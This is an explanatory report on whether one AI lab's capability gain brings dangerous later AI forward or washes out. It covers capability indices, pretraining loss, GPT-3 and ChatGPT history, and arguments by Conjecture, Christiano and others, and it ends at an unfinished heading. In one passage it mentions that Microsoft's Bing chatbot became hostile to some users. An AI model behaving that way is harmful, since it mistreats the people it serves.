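# Does One AI Lab's Speed-up Bring Later AI Forward, or Does It Wash Out?

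## What it means for one lab's gain to persist

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and occasionally one of them reaches a new level of ability some months before anyone else would have. People who worry about the dangers of later systems disagree about whether such a gain persists. It may bring later, more dangerous levels forward too. Or it may wash out, meaning that those levels arrive when they would have anyway, because computing power, chip supply and investment determine the timing.

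Suppose a lab pushes hard and in January reaches a level of capability that some lab would otherwise have reached in July. Suppose also that a more dangerous level, perhaps a system that can do all of an AI lab's research without people, was due three years after that July. The dangerous level could now arrive six months early, one month early, or on its original date.

### Lead, frontier and arrival date

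In this example, "six months ahead" could describe the lab's position relative to its rivals, to the present state of the technology, or to the date when AI reaches the dangerous level.

A lab's lead is how long the next lab takes to match it. If a lab releases a system in January and its closest rival matches it in April, the lead was three months. Because both labs exist, an observer can work out the lead from those two dates. For roughly a year after its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

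The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. In the example, it passes the first level in January instead of July, so the present frontier is six months early. This figure is harder to establish than a lead because the July date is counterfactual. It is when the frontier would have passed that level without the lab, or without the lab's push. These two counterfactuals can give different dates. A lab that slows down still has its researchers and chips. If the lab had never existed, some of those people and some of that money would have gone to its rivals, who might then have reached the level in May.

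The arrival date is the date on which any lab first reaches a stated level, usually a dangerous one. The question of persistence is about this date, which can move independently of any lab's lead. Suppose the rival catches up in April by copying what the first lab published. The lead is gone, but every lab now works from a higher starting point, and the dangerous level may still come six months early. Conversely, a lab might stay ahead for three years by hiring its rivals' best people and buying chips they would have bought, while the date of the dangerous level hardly changes.

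The persistence share is the number of months by which the dangerous level arrives early, divided by the number of months gained now. If a six-month gain now brings the dangerous level six months early, the share is 1, or full persistence. If the level comes one month early, the share is one sixth, about 0.17. If it comes on its old date, the share is 0, or complete wash-out. The share could exceed 1 if the early gain compounds, and it could fall below 0 if the gain frightens governments into strict rules that delay the dangerous level past its old date. The share also depends on how far off the dangerous level is, since most of a gain might last for one year and very little of it for three.

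### What makes systems more capable

Labs train a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, computers adjust a huge set of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of text. The second stage is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

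Training compute is the number of operations a lab uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of training compute. A lab that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train an equally capable model with half the compute, or a more capable model with the same compute. To a first approximation, compute and efficiency multiply, so doubling both has the same effect as quadrupling compute alone.

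A lab needs researchers and money to get better methods and chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which compete with training for the same chips. A lab with brilliant researchers but few chips may therefore have more ideas than it can test. Money pays for chips, electricity, data and salaries.

Much of the disagreement about persistence is about what makes these inputs grow. A calendar-driven input grows on its own schedule, whatever AI can do. For example, a chip factory takes years to build, and an AI breakthrough does little to speed up one already under construction. A capability-driven input grows because AI has become more capable. Sales are one example, since a better model brings in customers whose payments buy more chips. AI labour is becoming another. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that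 AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. It proposed measures that would let the public track how much of the research AI performs and how labs divide up their compute.

Money does not fit neatly into either kind. A company may order chips years ahead on a fixed budget, and its investors may then increase that budget after one impressive release.

### How to tell that a level has been reached

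These dates mean little without a scale for comparing AI systems. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) work poorly over long periods because, within a few years or even months, the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

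The central equation, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out in the course of a long critique, is short:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The symbol σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them. This puts even two models that never took the same test on one scale, provided other models link their tests.

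The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The index is useful for questions about dates because its top score rises steadily. Epoch AI found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, the six months in the example correspond to about seven points.

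A seven-point gain is small given the errors in the scores. In one set of Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, which is about as wide as the gain one would be trying to detect. Highly specialised models may also score low on the index while being very good at their speciality, and developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. A single overall number also hides uneven strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models are better at programming, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. This matters if the dangerous level depends on one skill. Finally, a system that a lab keeps entirely to itself has no public score, though it may be the true frontier.

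Lewis argues that the index shows fairly reliably which of two models is better, but that the distance it shows between them depends on the curve the statisticians chose and on which benchmarks people happened to write. If test-makers respond to reasoning models by writing tests of reasoning, the index may show a burst of progress that comes partly from the new tests.

Measuring persistence in months partly avoids this problem, because dating an arrival requires knowing only whether a system is above or below the stated level, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. The counterfactual date still depends on the scale. Nobody observed the July date in the example; an analyst typically gets such a date by extending the earlier trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale will bend on another. Converting points to months can also mislead. A model seven points above the trend line is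 six months ahead of the trend, but not necessarily six months ahead of what would have happened without the lab, because the lab's own earlier models helped to make the trend.

Anthropic has an internal version of the index, usually written AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that it uses the same method with the company's own benchmarks added. This means it can cover models before release, but outsiders cannot recompute it. Scores on the two scales are similar but not interchangeable. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scores about 147 on the public index and 149 on Anthropic's, a difference of nearly two months at the recent pace. The first published chart gave the anchor value of 130 to the wrong model, because Anthropic had released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company corrected this with its next release. In its safety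 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also cautioned that the size of an upward bend in the AECI trend varied significantly when its staff changed the data or the method.

Pretraining loss uses no test questions and measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every word or word fragment in the text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 41 percent, on a geometric average.

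In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large body of data. On that view, the loss matters because it directly tracks the source of progress, without the distortions from the choice of test questions.

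Dating the frontier by loss alone leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Some of his figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149, so loss alone would have put those two models in the wrong order. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the size of the omission using open-weight models. Among such reasoning models with equal loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best ones did.

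Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI computes its figures on a fixed sample of its own code. Anthropic uses different code, from its own company. Models also split text into fragments differently, which changes the score, one of the complaints in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). One can compare how steeply two labs' curves fall, but it would be a mistake to subtract one lab's loss from another's to get a lead in months.

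### Why the question comes up

Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe have chosen to build it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, is the standard example. In the post where he published the company's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that improves AI in a loop nobody supervises. A lab with such fears hopes that being at the frontier will let it do better safety research and influence how others behave, but it may also speed up the technology it fears.

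The usual defence is that others would have done it anyway. This can mean that somebody else would have reached the January level by July, which limits the present gain to six months but leaves the date of the dangerous level open. It can also mean that the dangerous level would have arrived on the same day regardless, in which case the persistence share is close to zero. People often give good reasons for the first claim and then assume the second. How much harm a six-month shift would do is a separate input to any estimate of the lab's net effect on risk.

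There are three main views on how much of one lab's gain persists. The first is that the whole path moves earlier, because each generation of systems builds on the one before it and labs start the next step sooner. The second is that progress returns to its trend, because chips, electricity and investment arrive on schedules that one lab's success barely affects. The third is that AI-run research is decisive, because a better system that arrives months early also starts work on its successors months early, and its discoveries in that time make the gain last or even grow.

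## The case that the whole path moves earlier

People who think the whole path moves earlier start from how labs decide what to work on. Suppose one lab uses most of its scarce chips to test a single idea, and it works. Its rivals now know the idea works, so they drop some of their own experiments and copy it. Within months several labs are improving the method, and any discovery that depends on it can come sooner. Investors and talented newcomers also see the result and enter the field earlier than they would have. On this view, the field stays further along than it would have been, even if the first lab soon loses its lead.

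### What a demonstration does to rivals

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. OpenAI published it in May 2020, and it was more than a hundred times the size of the company's previous language model. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates that it came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected from the trend in training compute, most likely because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its rivals. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and its sister lab DeepMind by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

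Cottier concludes in his summary of Rethink Priorities' project *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that both labs already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that language models improve so predictably with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitation more than anything else he looked at, including donated computing time and free software. The excitement peaked some time after the GPT-3 paper came out, when users began posting on Twitter what they had got the model to do.

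The 11-month figure is uncertain. It is a weighted average of three estimates: 25 months from the average trend in training compute, 2 months from a version that accounts for the most expensive models being well above that trend, and 12 months from a remark by one researcher. Cottier thinks the first is probably too high, and without it the weighted average falls to about five months. DeepMind had also begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that this work started soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication.

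Something similar seems to have happened with reasoning models. A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, recalled that researchers everywhere had been toying with reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the steps a model writes out before it answers), but put vast resources into it only after OpenAI released o1, the first model to show it working, in September 2024. Around the end of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), republished in full by Inside Retail. The idea was therefore widely known before o1, but labs had not committed to it, and it is harder to say how long they would have taken to do so without OpenAI.

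### Conjecture's argument

Conjecture, a company that works on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), argues forcefully for this view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The piece addresses people who see more than a 10 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, ends in catastrophe. Progress in a field often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens once researchers have exhausted the current direction. Conjecture argues that even a slight speed-up early in the exponential part can bring the first lethal system significantly closer.

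Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year, and one lab's push raises it by 41 percent overnight, which is half a year's growth. Reaching eight times the starting level would then take two and a half years instead of three, and every later level would also arrive six months earlier. The capability gap between the curves with and without the push would keep widening, so a graph of them can suggest a larger speed-up than six months.

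The same holds for any shape of curve so long as the speed of progress depends only on the level the field has already reached:

dC/dt = f(C)

Here C is capability, t is time, and f is any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. A lab that jumps to a higher level skips the time the field would have spent getting there. Everything afterwards follows the old path, earlier by exactly that much, so the persistence share is exactly 1, however steep the curve. This result no longer follows if the speed of progress also depends on the date, for instance because a new generation of chips goes on sale in a particular year.

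The S-curve adds a complication that Conjecture does not pursue. If the dangerous level lies above the point where the current direction flattens, reaching the plateau six months earlier brings that level forward only if the next direction also starts sooner. It might, since researchers who run out of easy gains look elsewhere, but its start could also depend on an unrelated discovery.

Conjecture disputes two defences that safety-minded researchers give for advancing AI, using Paul Christiano as its example of both. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. RLHF made chatbots much more usable. His first defence was that others would have developed it anyway. He wrote that other techniques worked nearly as well at the time, and that as RLHF grew more valuable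 it became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop it. He also expected each extra person in a busy field to add less than the one before.

Conjecture answers that AI research was nothing like an efficient market. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and they were under little commercial pressure before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group could go unused for a long time. Finding an idea earlier moves later progress forward, even if someone else would eventually have found it. Conjecture also objects that if every alignment researcher excuses their own contribution as too small to matter, the contributions together will matter. That is a fair reason for a whole community to adopt a stricter rule, but it doesn't help estimate how many months earlier any one contribution makes later AI arrive.

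The second defence is that holding back creates an overhang, meaning unused potential (such as idle chips or untried methods) that allows a fast catch-up once someone exploits it. Christiano argued that if researchers avoid RLHF, people will underestimate what AI systems can do, and progress will be slower now but faster and more abrupt later. If so, the persistence share is low, because the progress a lab holds back now arrives later in a bigger jump.

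Conjecture replies that nobody can draw a clear line between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its intermediate steps. For a few years, the technique was known mainly to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once it became public, labs began training models to do it, and the models improved considerably. Conjecture infers that progress was slower while few people knew about the technique.

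The chain-of-thought example is good evidence that publicity matters. It does less to refute Christiano, who also expects slower progress while people overlook a method. The disagreement is over how much of the lost time labs make up once they adopt it. If the labs that finally adopted chain-of-thought had better models and more chips than they would have had earlier, they may have made up some of that time, but this example alone cannot settle how much. Other critics of the labs have raised a separate objection to the overhang defence, that using more chips creates demand for more chips. After OpenAI's models became popular, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia expanded production, so using up the overhang helped to replenish it.

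### The founders of Anthropic

One critic within the AI safety community uses this reasoning to argue that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists", mostly during their years at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and other future founders worked on the 2020 paper that popularised scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their size, data and training compute grow. The critic says this paper and GPT-3 showed competitors which research direction to pursue.

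The journalist Karen Hao has reported how GPT-2 helped OpenAI get the money and chips for GPT-3. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against a first investment of $1 billion in OpenAI, and a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 helped persuade him. Microsoft then supplied a supercomputer with ten thousand chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot, but some colleagues argued for growing more gradually.

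Amodei's group believed that if they did not scale up language models, another company soon would. The critic disputes this, citing Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying GPT. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. By Hao's account, Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook executives were no keener when their researchers asked for similar resources, and large Chinese investments also came after ChatGPT. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

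That estimate of a few years is hard to reconcile with Cottier's six months unless the two figures measure different things. DeepMind's researchers could build a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of its publication, so a few years seems too long for the capability itself, though it is more believable for executives' decision to commit enormous budgets. The critic also grants that others at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, were pushing in the same direction. If the future founders of Anthropic had refused to take part, OpenAI would probably still have scaled, but more slowly.

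The critic counts the founding of Anthropic as a second large acceleration, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic let users enter unusually long inputs in 2023, released a model that programmers liked in early 2024, and released an early agent that could operate a computer later that year. The critic concedes that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art.

### Why a figure for three labs says little about one

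The LessWrong commenter who described the rush into reasoning models also guessed that AGI might come five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped. The commenter argued that nobody else was pursuing AGI as effectively, because other companies were following these three, exploring dead ends, or making only a token effort.

The first lab to reach the dangerous level sets the arrival date, so we can't divide this delay by three and conclude that each lab is worth two or three years. Suppose Lab A would reach that level in 36 months, Lab B in 39, Lab C in 42, and the fastest other lab in 120. If all three stop, the level arrives seven years late. If only A stops, it arrives three months late. If only B or only C stops, it arrives on time. The seven-year delay happens only if all three stop, so it can't be split into a separate contribution from each lab.

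The commenter did think that stopping one lab would be significant, mainly as a step towards stopping all three. Another participant in the thread objected that if Anthropic stopped alone, the others would carry on. The reply was that a company giving up a multibillion-dollar business for fear of human extinction would alarm the public and its rivals' staff, and that many people would start to take the danger seriously. If so, the delay would come from a dramatic public act, and it could be large even if Anthropic's technical work had never moved any date.

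Labs also influence one another's speed, which the example with A, B and C leaves out. If A stops, B may hire A's researchers and buy its chips. B may also feel less need to hurry.

### Pressure on rivals

A longtime moderator of LessWrong holds a narrower version of the first view that rests largely on this last point. The moderator thinks Amodei's early work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably brought AGI a good deal closer, but that Anthropic's work now brings it only a little closer. Because few labs are at the frontier, one more puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products sooner and with less care. The moderator doesn't think Anthropic gives away many methods and, as far as the moderator knew, it had revealed little about reasoning models before OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek exposed the approach. The moderator worries more that another company racing openly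 makes firms and governments more hostile to one another, which could raise the risk without changing when later AI arrives.

The release of ChatGPT is the most vivid example of such pressure. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible, according to people who spoke to Reuters. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recalls a Forbes report with a different explanation, that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in favour of specialised products and returned to it after those failed to catch on inside the company. Both accounts could be true, but the second suggests that Anthropic had less influence on the release.

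Even if the rumour was decisive, it brought the product's release forward by about four months, and OpenAI already had the models it ran on. Any lasting effect would have to come from rivals and investors seeing sooner what those models could do. One critic's guess that Anthropic had brought AGI three to five months closer by mid-2023 depends heavily on that effect.

OpenAI has since come under pressure too, putting more resources into its programming tool, Codex, after Anthropic released a strong update to Claude Code in late 2025. This is a clearer case than ChatGPT of one lab changing what another works on. But a company that moves people to programming tools takes them off other work, so the change in direction is easier to see than any gain in overall speed.

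One lab adds less pressure in a crowded field, where the others already have reason to hurry. Critics replied in 2023 that almost nobody besides OpenAI and Anthropic had released anything at their level, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT for longer. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it gets weaker with every strong competitor that joins. One defender of the idea of a careful frontier lab worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but a year later thought the further harm was much smaller because ChatGPT had already started the race.

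### Would a rival soon have made the same move?

Most of the case assumes that rivals would otherwise have been slow. The history of science gives some reason to doubt that. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin hurried into print because Wallace had reached natural selection too. When the ingredients of a discovery are widely available, several people tend to find it at about the same time, so removing one person changes little. In AI, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published reasoning models on the same day in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1. Both had o1 as an example, so the coincidence shows that the method was within reach of several labs, but not whether either company would have bet on it unprompted.

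Cottier looked directly into independent discovery in the case of GPT-3 and thought it had played no significant part. He estimated for Rethink Priorities that, without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken about six months, again with a range of 1 to 18 months, before any other lab discovered either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the laws behind it. Both sides can use this, because OpenAI's rivals had not got there but probably would have within a year or so.

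Defenders of the first view point to longer gaps, such as the years in which chain-of-thought prompting stayed obscure, and note that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people whose direction is unpopular until it works. One participant in the LessWrong thread doubted that anyone else would have developed GPT a month later if Radford had decided not to pursue it. Another, a machine learning expert who gave up advancing AI about ten years earlier, recalled having several good ideas years before others did, but could not tell whether they would have come to anything. Evidence of this kind favours breakthroughs credited to a known person, because nobody writes histories of ideas that several labs would have had at about the same time.

 

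Simultaneous discovery limits how many months one lab's speed-up can gain, but that doesn't mean the gain washes out, because dangerous AI could still arrive earlier by all of those months.

Whether an earlier advance brings the next one forward depends on what was holding up the next one. Labs needed a strong language model before they could train a good reasoning model, so getting GPT-3 earlier plausibly brought reasoning models forward too. But if a later step needs a data centre that opens on a fixed date, another six months of practice with the earlier method will not let labs take that step before the data centre opens.

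## The case that progress returns to its trend

People who expect one lab's gain to wash out rely on three arguments. The first is that if this lab hadn't taken the step, another soon would have. The second is that an easy improvement can be made only once, so making it now slows later progress. The third is that chips and money limit how fast anyone can go, so a clever lab only reaches the limit sooner. The first concerns mostly how many months a lab gains today, while the other two concern how many of those months remain when AI reaches the dangerous level. People tend to treat all three as the same argument.

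Paul Christiano has used all three. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and in 2023 he defended that work against people who thought it had hastened dangerous AI.

### Someone else would have taken the step

Instead of training a model on people's preferences, as RLHF does, a lab can have people write good answers for the model to imitate. Christiano argued that this simpler method works nearly as well. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained each way, and the difference was real but modest. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use chatbot that appeared when few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. They would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out less than four months later.

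A critic who debated this with him thought that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, and that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up the method was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind had also described an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, was on that project too. Sparrow is therefore poor evidence that people unconnected to OpenAI's early work would have developed the method if OpenAI had not.

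The critic also pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became hostile to some users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it kept repeating itself and earlier models without RLHF hadn't. One poor product can't settle whether the alternatives were good enough, but it does show a gap in Christiano's comparisons, which covered ordinary tasks and not how a model behaves when users provoke it.

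Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress during his years there by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, so this estimate seems to allow for hardly any wash-out. The estimate is small because he thinks the original speed-up was small.

In a comment under Conjecture's post, he made a similar estimate of how much safety researchers in general speed up AI by accident:

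harm from speeding up AI ÷ benefit of the safety work = A × B × C

A is the number of people working on existential safety as a fraction of all AI researchers, which he put at 1 to 10 percent. B is how much these people advance capabilities if they ignore the problem, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, which he put at 10 percent. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which he put at 10. Multiplying the three gives a harm of 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. He lowered this to about 1 percent because he thinks research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings AI closer, and the rest comes from things like chips and experience with products.

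Christiano said that many people in the safety community put B nearer 100 percent, or even 1,000 percent for good alignment work. With A at 10 percent, the harm would then equal the benefit or be ten times as large. Either way, the formula contains no persistence share. It also applies to people who advance AI by accident. Frontier labs do so on purpose, and a B of 10 percent can't describe most of their work. Christiano thought the better case against safety-minded people at OpenAI was that they had helped train language models, not that they had developed RLHF.

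He has a more general reason to expect small effects. People say that OpenAI's founding, Google's caution, Microsoft's money and the release of GPT-3 each made a large difference to investment in AI, and he objected that these effects add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. He later pointed out that this objection is flawed because it adds the effects themselves rather than their variances. If the arrival date has a standard deviation of ten months, a hundred independent events that each shifted it by one month would account for all of the variation, since 100 × 1² = 10². But there is room for fewer than three independent events that each shifted it by six months.

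The broadest version of the replacement argument comes from Mechanize, a company that wants AI to take over entire jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, tax officials and the number zero. For AI, Barnett and his co-authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first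 existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Much of this evidence is about which technologies people will invent, and little of it is about when. Mesopotamians were writing some two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica, yet Barnett and colleagues count both as examples of the same pattern. The telephone example does concern dates, but it is famous partly because the race was so close. Even the GPT-4 example leaves two years in which a lab could have moved the date. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hasten or delay a technology, and they finish by inviting software engineers to help them "accelerate the inevitable", which suggests they think one company can change the timing.

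Conjecture doubts that the field was bound to pursue large language models at all. Researchers could have concentrated on systems built from explicit symbols, or on small networks that each handle part of a problem. Conjecture thinks GPT-2 and GPT-3 made a single large, general language model the dominant approach. If so, without OpenAI, other researchers might have taken a different approach, and we can't assume that the field would have reached the same point a few months later.

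Replacement alone can wash out a gain only if a rival is close behind at the end. If two labs learn nothing from each other, and a six-month lead has shrunk to one month by the time the first lab reaches the dangerous level, one month of the gain is left.

### Borrowing from the future

Even if no rival is close, a lab's gain can shrink because the lab has used up improvements that would have driven later progress. Christiano's overhang defence of RLHF is that progress researchers hold back now comes faster later. He thinks spending works the same way, since a field that has kept its training runs small can increase them quickly once it stops holding back. He would therefore prefer the training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

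Later in 2023 he applied the idea to language-model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly so that it can split a task into steps and use tools. Companies were then spending billions on larger models, and he argued that if they were spending only millions on agents, small further investments could greatly improve what AI could do. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder" because investment would rise sharply once the incentives grew, and researchers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates between 0 and 0.9 days. In this report's terms, that is a persistence share of 0.5, with a range from 0.1 to 1.

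He also noted that this argument can't apply to every input. If every input to AI were one day further along, the world would be a day ahead, and the dangerous level would arrive one day early. The persistence shares of all the inputs, weighted by how much each contributes to progress, must therefore average 1. If better software has a share of 0.5 and makes up half of progress, the other half must have an average share of 1.5. Christiano expects the share for software to be below 1 and the shares for improvements in the quantity and quality of chips to be well above 1.

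Christiano guessed in 2023 that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the field would have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, roughly five years early. About half of the lead would have disappeared by then, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and would already have been paying for larger training runs.

Christiano and Conjecture also disagree about chain-of-thought prompting, which Conjecture cites to show that progress can slow when few people know about an idea. Christiano says that several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. It spread slowly, he says, because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work very well. If so, the slow spread barely delayed progress, because labs adopted the technique at about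 the time their models became good enough to use it. Conjecture answered that publicity about the technique also made models more impressive, which brought in customers and investors sooner. Christiano had already allowed for that, saying that any effect must have come almost entirely through investment.

If borrowing is common, progress should be slower after a large advance. Someone at AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-term questions about AI, described a first attempt to check this under the same post. The researchers compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, the typical quality of a technology depends only on the date:

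G(t) = G₀ × e^(At)

Here G₀ is the quality at the start, A is the growth rate and t is time. The quality of each new product falls near this curve, so a large advance today has no effect on what comes later, and the persistence share is 0. In the other model, advances of random size occur at random times and add up, so a large one makes every later level of quality arrive sooner.

The data covered AI and other technologies, and showed no sign that progress slowed after a large advance. This is only weak evidence against borrowing, because the dataset was small and the team did no rigorous statistics and never published the work. The commenter also thought a third model was closer to the truth, in which advances come from a limited stock and each one leaves fewer behind. The team didn't test that model because its data came from technologies whose progress hadn't yet slowed.

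Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, quotes a 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment. Some people take this steadiness as a sign that individual breakthroughs don't matter, but many small gains that all last would also add up to a smooth line.

### Chips and money as the limit

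In a comment on Conjecture's post, Christiano called it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring later AI forward by only half a year. However impressive AI looks, companies raise their spending in stages, chips improve gradually, new researchers need training, and products take time to build. A striking success can speed up all of these, but not by a full year.

His clearest example is about chips. If labs buy every AI chip on the market this year, they can train larger models next year. They can't increase model size again until TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, makes more, and the increase after that requires new factories. So the labs get one early boost and then slow down.

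The reverse case is a lab that waits while chips improve. Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at OpenAI thought it safest to reach AGI soon, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang" and progress from there to far more powerful systems would probably be slower. One reader of this argument roughly estimated the effect by assuming that better chips and better methods contribute equally to progress. If labs stop for six months while chip makers carry on, the labs gain three months' worth of progress from better chips when they resume, so the stop delays later AI by three months instead of six.

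How much of a gain the limit removes depends on the kind of gain. GPT-3 was ahead of its time mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its rivals. A lab can bring that kind of spending forward only until it reaches the limits of its budget and the chip supply. After that, its training runs can grow no faster than those limits do.

A better method, by contrast, can bring later progress forward without adding to the supply of compute. Suppose the supply of compute doubles every year whatever the labs do, and algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year, so that together they grow fourfold a year. A lab then finds a method that doubles efficiency overnight, which is worth half a year of progress. If the usual yearly doublings follow, every later level arrives half a year early.

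For a fixed supply of chips to wash out the gain from a better method, efficiency therefore also has to grow more slowly afterwards. Borrowing can cause that slowdown. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and chips limit how many experiments labs can run, then a lab that jumps ahead faces harder problems with no more chips to solve them. Progress then gradually returns to its old path. The gain can also disappear at once if the next step requires a minimum amount of compute that no method can replace. Christiano's position is strongest when both arguments hold, and it weakens if a lab's success brings in more chips.

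### When closing an overhang costs no time

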